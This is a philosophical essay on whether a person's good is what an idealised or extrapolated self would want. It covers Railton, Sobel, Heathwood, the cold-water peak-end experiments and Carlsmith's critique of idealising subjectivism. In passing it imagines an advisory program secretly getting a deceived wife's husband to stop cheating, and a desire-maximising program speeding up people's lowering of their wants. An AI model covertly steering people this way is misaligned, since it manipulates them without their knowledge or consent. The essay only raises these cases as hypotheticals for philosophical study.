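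A person's good cannot simply be whatever their idealised self wants, as crazy88 and the co-author show with an example. Somebody who wants to see a film needs to look up the times, but their fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look them up. In *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) gives a case that involves ability as well as information. An uneducated labourer's idealised self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems, so it wants a hard problem to work on, but such a problem would do little for the labourer.

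Railton's definition avoids both results by changing whose situation the want is about:

- Wants version: X is good for A if and only if A+ wants X.
- Advice version: X is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want X, were A+ to find himself in A's circumstances.

A+ has no use for the film times himself, but in A's place he would want to look them up. The philosopher Connie Rosati later called theories of this kind "ideal adviser" theories. Railton admits that an adviser may be unable to set aside the desires that came with full information, which would distort the advice. He treats this as a measurement problem, like the way asking people about their preferences tends to change the answers. He thinks it calls for caution but does not show that there is nothing to measure.

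A further difficulty is that people want many things that have little to do with their own good. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks whether the reader would rather save 10,000 acres of rainforest or get an important boost to their career. A fully informed person could choose the rainforest without thinking that it would make their own life go better. If every informed want counted towards a person's good, nobody could knowingly sacrifice their own good for anything else. Most idealising philosophers therefore exclude some wants, such as moral ones, but Sobel finds no convincing account of which to exclude. A program that predicted everything a person would want on reflection would learn about their values, including their concern for the rainforest, but it would still need a way to identify which wants concern their own well-being.

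### What the adviser could reasonably recommend

An adviser also needs a standard for its advice, and Shemmer argues that Railton does not supply one. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, this reveals John's goals, not what is good for the neighbour. An idealised self with new goals of its own might be no better a guide to the person's good. Requiring the idealised self to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because being benevolent means aiming at the other person's good, which the theory is supposed to define.

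Shemmer therefore imposes two weaker conditions: the advice must be reasonable, and it must respect the person's autonomy to the extent that somebody the person has good reason to trust could see why the person should accept it. Suppose a man is about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin. His idealised self can reasonably want him to lose the desire because somebody shows him that the glass holds petrol, since he already wants to stay alive. It cannot reasonably want the desire to disappear for no reason he could understand, since that would be a sort of mental breakdown. It also cannot give advice that assumes he knows everything it knows, because he would then be the idealised self and the advice would no longer be for him.

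Suppose he has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his idealised self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that his idealised self can tell him nothing that would make it rational for him to want vanilla, because no fact about vanilla connects it with his existing aims. In another case, a man in the mood for an action film goes to the latest James Bond and has a terrible time. It is a good action film, but watching it makes him wish for something subtler. A drama would have been better for him, yet no information available beforehand would have justified changing his mind. Shemmer finds only one reading of Railton's theory coherent, and on that reading the drama was not part of the man's good. Anyone who keeps the theory has to accept that a person's good includes only what they now want and what they could come to want for reasons that other people could check.

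A natural reply is that the man also wanted to enjoy the film, and his idealised self could have told him that he wouldn't. Shemmer answers that a desire theory is meant to explain what pleasure and well-being are, so it can't rely on a standing desire for pleasure. That answer has some force against a definition of pleasure or well-being, but much less against a program that recommends films, because the program doesn't have to define enjoyment. A long record of correct predictions would give the man a reason to trust it, even if it couldn't explain why Bond would bore him.

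### Extrapolated volition and the meaning of "right"

Railton's definition covers what is good for Lonnie and leaves open what is morally right. He accepts that some people may, because of how they are made, need unappealing things to flourish. He would criticise a cruel desire as immoral, but he would not deny that satisfying it could be good for the person who has it.

LessWrong's entry on extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to the word "right", as a metaethical theory, or a theory of what sort of property rightness is. According to the entry, someone who asks what is right is asking about the output of a logical function that evaluates possible states of the world. The function is what that person's present way of making decisions would become if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better.

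The entry compares rightness with the number of apples on a table. Six apples contain no ingredient of "sixness", but there really are six of them, because counting gives that answer. The function for rightness would be far more complicated than counting. It would start from everything the person now values and allow for arguments that might change their mind. It would also include their own standards for telling a valid argument from something that merely changes their mind, such as a spinning pattern that hacks the brain.

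Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that this need not explain morality away. Physicists discovered that heat is the disordered motion of particles, but warm water is still warm, and anyone who valued warmth can still value it. Arbital recommends treating "should" the same way. It concedes that one could call the argument circular, since it uses a rough idea of what people should do to show that they should keep the idea of "should".

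Even if what is right depends on a person's mind, changing their mind need not change what is right. Suppose a pill would make Fred want to kill people. If Fred asks now whether killing would be right after he took the pill, "right" refers to a function fixed by his present mind. According to that function, killing would still be wrong, so after taking the pill, Fred would want to do something that isn't right. Similarly, a drug that made him miscount the apples on a table would not change how many there were.

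A problem with this answer is that the drugged Fred could use the word "right" for the function that his new mind fixes, and then call killing right without contradicting his earlier self. The two would be talking about different things, as would any two people whose extrapolated wishes never converged. LessWrong accepts a related consequence, that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has made no mistake about what is right. It is not trying to do what is right, and no moral argument would change its behaviour. The theory therefore gives up the idea that a valid moral argument must persuade every rational mind.

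The best-known objection to identifying goodness with anything else is the open question argument, which G. E. Moore made famous in 1903. If "good" just meant "what extrapolated volition favours", then asking whether what it favours is good would be as trivial as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. The question doesn't seem trivial, so the two appear to be different. A reply on LessWrong is that the identity need not be obvious, and that people might have to think for a while and consider many arguments to see it. This is fair, since two mathematical expressions can be equal even when proving it takes pages. But the reply answers the objection without giving any reason to believe that the identity holds.

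### Defining the good and finding it out

In LessWrong's metaethical theory, extrapolation is part of what "right" means. But crazy88 and the co-author treat a single person's CEV as a way to find out what is good for that person, and say that an objection to one use may not affect the other. For example, Sobel argued in 1994 that no idealised self could experience and compare all the lives open to a person. If a person's good is defined as what such a self would want, this objection threatens the whole theory. If the idealised self is only a source of evidence, a program that could compare many lives but not all might still give useful advice. Conversely, proof that no computer could carry out the procedure would make it useless as a technique but would not refute the definition, because a definition does not have to be usable.

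Idealising a person differs from extrapolating them. An idealised self can have whatever perfections a theory specifies, such as infinite speed of thought. An extrapolated self is what the actual person would become after certain changes or experiences, and it need not be perfect. Coherent extrapolated volition uses extrapolation, so a proof that a perfect self is impossible would not by itself show that a person has no extrapolated volition.

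But a method for finding a person's good needs a definition of that good. In his comment on the essay, Yudkowsky compares the task with writing a chess program. The programmer needs a condition that a computer can check, such as whether a series of moves ends in a win. Being told that a good move is wise, well informed and won't later turn out to be bad doesn't help. No computer can search every continuation, but an exact definition of the best move gives the program something to approximate. Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation to make doing good computable in the same way, by giving a model of a person's decisions more true beliefs and running it for longer.

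In that comparison, extrapolation looks like part of the target, and objections to the definition matter again. They matter less to someone who thinks a person's good is, say, happiness, and uses extrapolated wants only as evidence of it. That person needs a separate argument that better-informed people want what makes them happy.

### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch challenged these definitions in a 2005 paper, "Why Idealize?". As Sobel (2009) recounts it, Enoch compares wants with a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be correct and there would be no reason to improve the watch. In the same way, if there is an independent truth about what is good for a person, it makes sense to correct their wants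 to match it. If instead their wants make things good for them, it is unclear why we should idealise those wants rather than use the ones they actually have.

Defining a person's good by their actual wants gives bad results, such as counting an unwise marriage to a high-school sweetheart as good for them. Enoch thinks that adding idealisation just to avoid those results is ad hoc. Another defence of idealisation is that people already trust their wants more when they can vividly imagine what they are choosing. Enoch replies that they do so because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value to get right. He exempts only philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it. Sobel points out that this exemption covers many of the leading idealisers, including Railton.

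Sobel's main reply is that a want based on a false picture of something is not a want for that thing. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which is not the one she would get. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, a careful experimenter would make sure the taster was equally hungry for each one, have them clear their palate between tastings, and vary the order. This gives the taster an accurate impression of each flavour. The experimenter doesn't need to know the favourite in advance, or to suppose that one flavour is best regardless of what the taster likes. Idealisation does track independent facts, but these are about what the options would be like, not how good they are. Sobel credits Sidgwick with the same thought, that the desires that matter are those of someone with a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual",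 of what getting the thing would be like.

He adds that anyone rigging a theory to get the answers they wanted would hardly pick a procedure whose results are so hard to know. Enoch rejected the reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply gives a principled reason to correct ignorance, and it explains why an idealised self might need only the facts that affect what an option would be like. He concedes that the reason weakens if nobody could have the perfect forecast. The reason also supports only part of CEV: telling Fred what is in the boxes, and perhaps showing him vividly what killing Steve would be like. Fred might picture the killing accurately and still want it out of hatred, so a better forecast gives no reason to remove the hatred before consulting him. Yudkowsky relied on Fred's own wish to stop hating to justify that step. A program used only to find out what is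 good for Fred can avoid Enoch's challenge, because it resembles the ordinary watch, but somebody then has to say what the program tracks in the way the watch tracks the time.

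## The view that a life is good only if the person living it enjoys or wants it

Some philosophers think a program that advises a person on what is good for them should base its advice on how their life feels to them, or on what they actually want, rather than on what a wiser version of them would want. Their best argument is that the actual person has to live the life. Suppose a program correctly predicts that a woman who loves painting portraits would, with full information and decades of thought, want her actual self to take up pure mathematics. She follows the advice and is bored for forty years. The idealised woman who would have approved of this life never existed, and it is hard to see how the actual woman benefited from giving up painting.

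A defender of extrapolation will say that a competent program would have foreseen her boredom and advised against mathematics, and sometimes that answer works. But the critics have several separate reasons for thinking that her boredom matters whatever her idealised self would say.

### What has to reach the person

For hedonists, a person's good consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, so an idealised self's wishes matter only as a clue to how the person will feel. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) describe the natural way to measure an episode, which is to add up feeling over time. By this method, nine painful injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections, and an extra moment of misery always makes an episode worse.

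Few philosophers accept that pleasure is the whole of well-being, but a hedonist can defend a narrower claim. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, distinguishes how well a life goes from how well it goes "from the inside", which depends only on how the experience of living it compares with the experience of the other lives the person could have had. Campbell argues that hedonism gives the best account of how well a life goes from the inside, even if it fails as an account of well-being in general. This claim is plausible, and it implies that the bored mathematician's life is bad in one important way, but not that she gained nothing from the mathematics.

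Under the stronger experience requirement, nothing can benefit a person unless it enters or affects their experience. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. On a simple desire theory the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible. Heathwood points out that a desire theorist can avoid this result by counting only the fulfilments a person is aware of. The theorist must then accept that a husband's affair does his wife no harm if she never finds out and it never affects her in any other way.

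Jennifer Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being: What Matters Beyond the Mental?*, sets out Shelly Kagan's argument for something close to this requirement. Kagan argues that a benefit to someone must make a difference to that person, and that a person is no more than a mind and a body, so an event that changes neither cannot have benefited them. Hawkins does not find this decisive. She thinks it seems compelling because people test it on cases like Parfit's stranger, where the person never hears the good news. It is less compelling when the benefit is knowledge, which is a relation between a mind and the world.

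Her distinction matters for anyone designing a program to help people. A deceived wife lacks both the faithful husband she wants and knowledge of her own life. If only the facts matter, a program could help her by secretly getting her husband to stop cheating. If knowledge matters, it could help her by telling her about the affair, though this would not change what had happened.

Philosophers usually reject the experience requirement because of Nozick's experience machine, which most people say they would refuse to enter. *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010) reports a study in which Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave. Nearly nine in ten chose to stay when told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and about half did when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.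 If people cared most about contact with reality, far more should have left for Monaco. People therefore seem to refuse the machine partly because they are attached to whatever life they think they already have.

Dan Weijers tried to remove that attachment in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), partly by asking people to choose for a stranger who had unknowingly divided his time between reality and a machine. The answers split almost evenly. These surveys make the machine a much weaker argument against hedonism, but they don't support hedonism, since about half the respondents still preferred reality when the machine offered the better experience.

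Railton, whose theory relies on an idealised self, requires that whatever is valuable in itself for a person be connected with what would appeal to that person to some extent, "at least if he were rational and aware". Heathwood quotes this passage and agrees that it is hard to believe anyone could benefit from things that leave them unimpressed for ever. A lifetime of mathematics could still meet Railton's requirement for the portrait painter, whom it does not attract, because the idealised painter is rational and aware and finds mathematics fascinating. The requirement rules out only goods that would not appeal even to the idealised self.

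Critics of extrapolation need a version of this view without Railton's qualification, and that version is harder to defend. Campbell describes an addict who must give up his addiction but will never be able to appreciate the change. It doesn't seem absurd to say that he is better off, for the sake of his dignity or autonomy. The philosopher L. W. Sumner nevertheless held that nothing benefits a person unless they have a favourable attitude to it. Sobel (1997), in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, objects that this condition is much too strong when applied to comparisons between options. If X can be better for someone than Y only when they prefer X to Y, then someone who would rather save the rainforest than advance their career could not be better off advancing their career.

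### Taking wants as they are

Other critics keep the desire theory and drop the idealised self. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends the version that adds up fulfilments and frustrations, and counts only what people actually want for its own sake:

well-being = (total intensity of satisfied desires) − (total intensity of frustrated desires).

Heathwood's answer to the case of the cherry pie also applies to people who know that what they want will be bad for them. A man who knows he needs a tooth drilled may still want to stay away from the dentist. Under the theory, skipping the appointment is bad for him overall because it will lead to months of toothache, so there is no need to ask what a braver or better-informed version of him would want. If he were going to die that evening whatever he did, the theory would imply that skipping the dentist was good for him,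 which seems right.

Heathwood also requires that a person still want the thing while getting it. Henry Sidgwick had complained of "Dead Sea apples", things that people badly want and then find worthless. In Heathwood's example, an insomniac sees a late-night advertisement for a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair and longs to own one. Getting it does not benefit him if he has stopped wanting it by the time it arrives, but it does if he is delighted with it. Heathwood sees no reason to discount that delight because an advertisement started it. On this theory, the bored mathematician also gains nothing from mathematics, since she doesn't want it while she is doing it.

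Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, rejects the two main reasons for correcting people's wants before counting them: that wants resting on false beliefs should not count, and that wants people lack only through ignorance should. He concludes that the desire-fulfillment theory is better without the correction. *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (Lin 2019) and *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being* (Lemaire 2016) also defend doing without it.

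Ignorance looks like the harder case for these theories, but they can count the satisfaction of desires a person doesn't have yet. Dave, the loner who has never thought of getting a cat, has no present desire that a cat would satisfy. If somebody gave him one, though, he would soon want its company and have it, so a program built on actual wants could recommend the cat. It would have to forecast how the real Dave would feel about living with one, which is a more ordinary question than what an infinitely well-informed Dave would advise.

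The approach is weak where the predicted desires are suspect. People who cannot get what they want may train themselves to want only what they have, and the theory then implies that they are doing well. A program that tries to maximise satisfied desires might speed up that training. An extreme case is Muehlhauser and Helm's machine that rewires people to want only to lie on the ground. Heathwood's requirement that the person really want the thing at the time does not solve this problem, because the rewired people really do want to lie there.

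### Four gaps between the verdict and the enjoyment

The 2011 LessWrong post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrated how knowledge can spoil a pleasure by claiming that nobody who already knew a film would watch it. Fred might love a detective film because he doesn't know who the murderer is. An extrapolated Fred who knows everything would know the ending and have no wish to watch the film. If the program reports what that Fred wants to do this evening, the actual Fred misses a film he would have enjoyed. The post raised the same problem for curiosity, which depends on not yet having the answers.

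An idealised self may also care about things other than pleasure. Campbell imagines Jackie, who thinks her life could not go any better and doesn't know that her husband has been sleeping with her sister for years. After seeing a film about a woman in exactly this position, Jackie calls that woman's life pitiable and says her own would not be worth living if her husband and sister did that to her. A program could reasonably infer that Jackie, if she knew more, would want to know the truth, and so favour telling her even though this would end her happiness. But Campbell adds that after learning about the affair, Jackie might judge her own life less harshly than she judged the woman's in the film, because she would notice friendships and projects that she had undervalued. The program would have to decide whether to rely on the judgment she made after the film or the one she would make after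 learning about the affair.

Even if the idealised self cares only about enjoyment, the actual person may be unable to enjoy the same things. James Griffin, for example, accepts that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated what it was like, but says that giving it to him now would do him no favour unless it were part of a plan to train his palate.

A program might record that Fred would rate a swim in a cold lake at nine out of ten, but nobody has enjoyed a swim as a result (leaving aside models so detailed that they might be conscious). A machine without feelings can still know what is good for beings who have them, though some people deny this. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can predict that one will hurt and prescribe the right painkiller. But the lack of feeling does make one kind of error harder to catch. A program can't notice, as a person can, that following bad advice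 has made it miserable. It has only its records of what people said and did, and will repeat any mistakes in them.

### Asking what the actual person should do

The first commenter on the 2011 post thought its author had misunderstood whom the extrapolated self is advising. As in the advice version of Railton's theory, the standard is what the better-informed Fred thinks the original Fred should want. For example, the commenter would happily recommend a film they had enjoyed without wanting to see it again.

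This deals with the film, because the informed Fred knows that the actual Fred hasn't seen it and would love it, so he recommends it without revealing the ending. The post's author had another worry, which is harder to answer. If a machine could discover anything people asked it to, research might feel pointless even when nobody asked, because every unsolved problem would be one that people had chosen to solve the slow way. He doubted that a Nobel prize in economics would be worth much in such a world. One commenter replied that if the mere availability of the answers became a serious human problem, a system designed to solve human problems would make them unavailable. That reply is consistent, but it relies on the system detecting the problem before any harm is done.

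The reply mostly handles the caviar case too. An adviser who knows Griffin's palate would suggest something else for dinner. But Heathwood points out that the adviser might have other motives. Griffin's refined self could find the present Griffin's ignorance so pathetic that he wishes him ill, or wants him to eat the caviar anyway. Requiring the adviser to care only about Griffin's good would be circular, for the reason Shemmer gave. A program could avoid this by predicting whether Griffin will like the caviar and ignoring what his refined self thinks of him. But then whether he likes it decides the matter, as the critics wanted, and his refined self plays no part.

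The reply does not resolve Jackie's case. An informed Jackie advising her ignorant self can know exactly how miserable the truth will make her and still advise telling her, because she minds living in a false marriage more than being unhappy. She knows whose situation she is judging. A hedonist and a theorist who trusts informed wants will disagree about whether her advice is good, even if they agree on every prediction about how Jackie would feel, with the hedonist calling it bad. The painter's boredom raises the same difficulty if her idealised self foresaw it and thought the mathematics worth it.

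Changing the question put to the program does not address the worry that it feels nothing. A better answer is that a doctor can treat kidney stones without having them.

### Wanting without liking, and bad forecasts

The critics' two favourite measures, enjoyment and actual wants, can also differ from each other. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the brains of some rats. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube-feeding, but when sugar solution reached their mouths they still licked their lips as normal rats do. They seemed to like sugar without wanting it. Berridge thinks the reverse helps explain addiction, in which people can intensely want a drug they don't much like. If pleasure and desire depend on different brain systems, as Muehlhauser and Helm also reported, a program that measured how hard people pursue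 something would measure desire rather than the pleasure that matters to a hedonist.

People use "want" both for finding something truly appealing and for just being disposed to go and get it. Heathwood thinks this distinction may answer the objection from Parfit's addictive drug, which people crave every morning but do not enjoy. If only the first kind of wanting counts, the morning dose adds nothing to the addict's well-being. But then a program can't infer what is good for a person from their behaviour, because both kinds of wanting lead people to do the same things.

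Asking people what they will enjoy is not a reliable way to find out. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, in *Immune Neglect* (1998), asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after winning or losing tenure. They expected to be much less happy if they lost. Former assistant professors who had lost it, some of them within the previous five years, were about as happy as those who had won. The study compared different people, so it can't show how wrong any one forecast was, but the forecasters expected a larger and longer effect than the others reported. An idealised self with accurate foresight would not make this mistake, which is a point in favour of idealising, but that doesn't help a program that learns about the future by asking people to predict it.

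### Ninety seconds in cold water

People can be wrong about experiences they have just had. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, paid 32 male students $10 each to put their hands in cold water. In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while hidden pumps warmed the water by about one degree, which still hurt. The experimenters varied the order of the trials and which hand came first. Throughout, the students used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. They knew from the start that there would be three trials, but learned only after the second that they could choose which of the first two to repeat.

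Since the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, someone trying to minimise pain would choose the short one. Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the long one. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, and six of them chose the short one. In a repeat without the dial, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

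Most of the students remembered the long trial as causing less discomfort overall. They generally knew that it had lasted longer, but this had little effect on their choice. One muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake, and doubt that anybody offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred another half-minute in slowly warming water.

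They explain this by the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode mainly by its worst and last moments and largely neglect how long it lasted. The same pattern appeared in colonoscopy patients, whose procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. The length of the procedure had no significant effect on how bad they later said it was. The doctors and nurses in the room, who also rated each patient's discomfort, neglected length as well. A program trained on the judgements of attentive observers would also neglect duration.

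Later research supports the rule, with some limits. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined the existing studies and found a large peak-end effect that held across conditions and was stronger than the effect of duration. *The Hedonics of Debt*, a 2020 study of car loans, found that people were much less willing to buy when the final or monthly payments rose, but that lengthening the loan until the car cost 40 per cent more than its retail price had no significant effect.

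Evidence from everyday life had been mixed until Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) used much larger samples in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*. They asked 1,889 people in Germany and Poland how they felt, four or five times a day for four weeks, and collected 131,575 reports. Afterwards the participants said how happy they had been. The best or worst times and the most recent ones influenced these answers disproportionately. The size of the effect depended on the wording of the question, and whole weeks had more influence than single moments. So memory distorts people's accounts of their own happiness outside the laboratory too, but carefully worded questions can reduce the distortion.

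### Three programs and one tub of water

Suppose a program has to choose the third trial for a typical student. It could follow his feelings from moment to moment, his memory, or the choice he would make if he were informed. The average readings are enough to work out roughly what it would choose in each case. Discomfort averaged 8.4 after a minute of the short trial and 8.3 after a minute of the long one. Over the rest of the long trial, it fell by an average of 2.65 points, to about 5.7.

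| Program follows | Short trial | Long trial | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment-by-moment feeling, added up | The first minute's discomfort | The same, plus about 210 | Short |
| Memory (average of worst and last readings) | 8.4 | 7.0 | Long |
| Informed choice | Depends on what "informed" means | Depends on what "informed" means | Either |

The first minute is nearly the same in both trials, so only the last 30 seconds matter to the program that adds up feelings. If discomfort fell steadily from 8.3 to 5.7, it averaged 7.0, which over 30 seconds adds 210 units of discomfort. The memory program instead averages the worst and last readings, so it rates the trial with the milder ending as better.

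The informed student's choice is less clear. If somebody describes both trials to him beforehand and points out that the long one only adds pain, he will probably choose the short one. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree to extra pain just to improve a future memory. But patients who had gone through both versions would mostly choose the longer one, and people usually regard experience as better information than a description. Brandt and Railton both wanted the idealised self to have vivid knowledge, which favours the student who has felt the water, and to make no mistakes in reasoning, which favours the student who takes the extra 30 seconds into account. Kahneman and colleagues thought the question of which preference should have authority might have no straightforward answer.

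A student could also consider everything and still choose the long trial. The extra pain lasts half a minute, and she may remember the episode for years. If remembering the short trial is unpleasant enough, the program that adds up feelings should also choose the long trial, because remembering is an experience too. In that case, it would have picked the short trial only because it stopped counting when she took her hand out of the water. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, raises the practical question of whether doctors ought to prolong a painful procedure when doing so would make it end more gently.

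Adding a third option can lead all three programs to different choices. The laboratory could offer to give $100 to a children's hospital if the student keeps her hand in water that stays at 14°C for 90 seconds. The program that adds up feelings still picks the short trial, and the memory program still picks the long one with the milder ending. A student who cares about the hospital, and who knows exactly how much the water will hurt and how she will remember it, might choose the donation. A hedonist would say that she has made herself slightly worse off for a good cause. Heathwood could say that she is better off, provided her desire for the hospital to have the money is strong enough and she still has that desire when the money arrives.

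## The view that no idealised self can settle what a person should value

Someone can doubt the authority of an idealised self without thinking that enjoyment or present wants should take its place. In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that no hypothetical version of a person has authority over them unless they choose to grant it. He was criticising a view he calls idealising subjectivism, though he was sympathetic to it and it had been roughly his own best guess. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would have a certain attitude to it, such as wanting or endorsing it, after some idealisation procedure. The word "because" excludes theories on which the idealised person discovers a value that exists regardless of their attitudes. Railton used idealisation to define what is good for a person, but Carlsmith's subject is everything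 a person should value, including other people's lives.

The view that an idealised self settles what a person should value is attractive because it allows people to be wrong about what they should value. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot without consciousness. Denny is about to buy a grand piano, although he knows that giving the money to a malaria charity would save several lives. He would donate it if he imagined those lives more vividly. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't.

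Only Alfred is mistaken about how to get what he wants. Denny already has the facts, so calling his choice an error requires ranking what he would want after vivid imagining above what he wants now. Carlsmith wonders whether people accept idealisation in cases like Denny's because they are thinking of cases like Alfred's.

### A machine with its values written in

Suppose programmers build a robot called Clippy and write "maximise paperclips" into the part of its code that holds its utility function. They can then make Clippy far cleverer and better informed, and read that part of the code again to see whether it still says the same thing. If V(*m*) is what the code of a machine *m* says, and P(*m*) is the machine after a procedure P, then P has preserved the machine's values when

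V(P(*m*)) = V(*m*).

Only some procedures will pass this test. But people can learn Clippy's values by reading its code, without idealising it.

Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot in their heads. Their beliefs, values and habits of thought form a tangle, which the idealisation procedure has to turn into something that does the job of Clippy's utility function. For a person *h*, the theory therefore defines V(*h*) as whatever P(*h*) values. The test now compares what P(*h*) values with itself, so every procedure passes, including a blow to the head that leaves someone wanting to eat bricks. The theory also can't favour the procedure that best tracks an independent truth about value, for the reason Enoch gave with his watch. Carlsmith accepts that someone might dispute his assumption. If people did have a hidden slot, the task would be to read it, and idealisation would be at most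 a way to do that.

### The galaxy-sized adviser

Carlsmith thinks that anything able to hold full information would be closer to a god than to a better-read, better-travelled version of the person. He therefore imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows Carlsmith the world he would most like to create, in which complex patterns of light bounce off tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something Carlsmith has no concept of, and galaxy Joe can't explain why it is good. He says warily that it is kind of like happiness, and compares it with abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is no.

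Joe could create either this world or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass, and he is drawn to the puppies. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a mistake of "truly ridiculous severity". In the story, Joe would agree if he went through the procedure that produced galaxy Joe. But Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has found something precious or has become an alien who merely started out as him.

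Yudkowsky's measure of distance offers a sensible policy here, since an AI that followed it would be very reluctant to impose a world Joe found incomprehensible. But it doesn't settle whether Joe would be mistaken to choose the puppies. Carlsmith also asks whether someone deciding whether to put their dog down should consult a galaxy-brained former version of the dog. If that seems absurd, a defender has to say why people are different. One difference is that people already ask themselves what they would think if they understood more. That gives them a reason to listen to some better-informed selves, though it is less clear that they should listen to one as remote as galaxy Joe.

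### A novel that turns readers into egoists

In another of Carlsmith's cases, a novel with no falsehoods or direct logical errors regularly converts its readers to egoism. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Before reading it, she would call the change brainwashing, but afterwards she would say the book had shown her a more compelling way to live. An idealisation procedure has to either include the novel or leave it out, and that choice may determine whether she ends up an egoist or an altruist.

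If an orator convinces someone that two plus two is five, arithmetic shows that he has misled them. The novel can't be checked in this way if values have no truth independent of what people would come to think. Carlsmith considers another test, which is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its message. A pattern of pixels that could make people believe anything would fail. Ordinary attachments would also fail to some extent, because someone who loves their home town would probably have loved a different one if they had grown up there. The novel might pass, since it could persuade people because of what it says.

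The LessWrong account of "right" relies on the person's own standards for telling an argument from a trick. Those standards would exclude the pixels, but they help less with the novel, because the altruist may have no settled view about whether it is a trick for a book to change her by showing her another way of life.

Carlsmith returned to manipulation in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, published in January 2026, when he was working at the AI company Anthropic. He argues that philosophers understand manipulation poorly outside obvious cases such as direct brainwashing, and that very capable AIs will face many cases unlike any that people have dealt with. He points out that if an AI foresees that a person's answer will depend on how it asks a question, it can't resolve its doubts just by asking. A program that tried to find out whether the altruist wanted the novel included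 would have the same problem.

### Choosing the procedure

Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right procedure. One is to specify it without reference to the person's attitudes, and the most promising candidate is to give the person full information. This is appealing because someone who knows all the facts has nothing left to learn from the world. But some people would rather not know certain things, and a defender of this approach would have to explain why their idealised selves must learn them anyway. What a person ends up valuing might also depend on the order in which they learn the facts, even if they eventually learn them all.

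Facts alone would not resolve a person's conflicts either. Carlsmith follows David Hume in holding that facts about the world can't tell anyone what to want for its own sake. If a few facts can't do this, neither can all of them, so galaxy Joe still has to choose between his competing desires. Philosophers often propose reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting his general principles and his judgements about particular cases until they fit together. But he then needs to know how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. In science, simplicity may be worth having because the truth is often simple, but that reason doesn't apply to a subject with no independent truth. Requiring him to be empathetic or calm when he decides relies on somebody's view that empathy and calm are good.

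A theorist could instead let the person's actual attitudes choose the procedure, as Yudkowsky did when he wrote of people being "more the people we wished we were". Carlsmith finds three problems with this:

- People may be torn about how to resolve their conflicts, as well as about what they want. Telling them to use the procedure they favour is then like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system.
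- As with Fred's conscience and his hatred, it is unclear why Harriet's wish to be rid of her cruelty should win, since both are desires.
- If people's present attitudes fix the procedure, they can't be wrong about the procedure. Yet someone who learned that their favourite way of reflecting would make them give up something they cherished might reasonably reject that way of reflecting.

The remaining option is to use the procedure that the person would choose if they were idealised. This is circular unless somebody specifies how to idealise them for that choice. The approval of the person a procedure produces isn't enough to justify it, because someone brainwashed into valuing only paperclips could be grateful for the treatment. Adding further checks leads to a regress. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years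 checking each step. He then asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, and compares the exercise to a game of naming the largest number.

The regress is a serious problem for a definition of value, but a practical method of estimating value can stop at ten copies because computing time is limited. The objection to giving Harriet's wish about her desires priority over the desires themselves applies to both the definition and the method, because a program also needs a rule for choosing between the wish and the desires.

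### Making up one's mind

Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values. Suppose a woman believes she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. By her own standard, she should now do whatever she would do, but she would try to do what she should. Looking to an idealised self no longer helps, because she is that self and has to choose.

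Carlsmith thinks the same is true of people with ordinary knowledge. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied, in effect, that the friend didn't have to accept that self's values and could treat them as one more fact to respond to. Idealised selves are still useful as advisers. Carlsmith sometimes consults an imaginary ghost of himself that can visit any place or time, and he would usually listen if it said "don't". If the ghost founded a civilisation that grew steadily stranger, he would trust it less. Eventually, deciding whether the civilisation had gone wrong would be more like creating an answer than trying to discover one.

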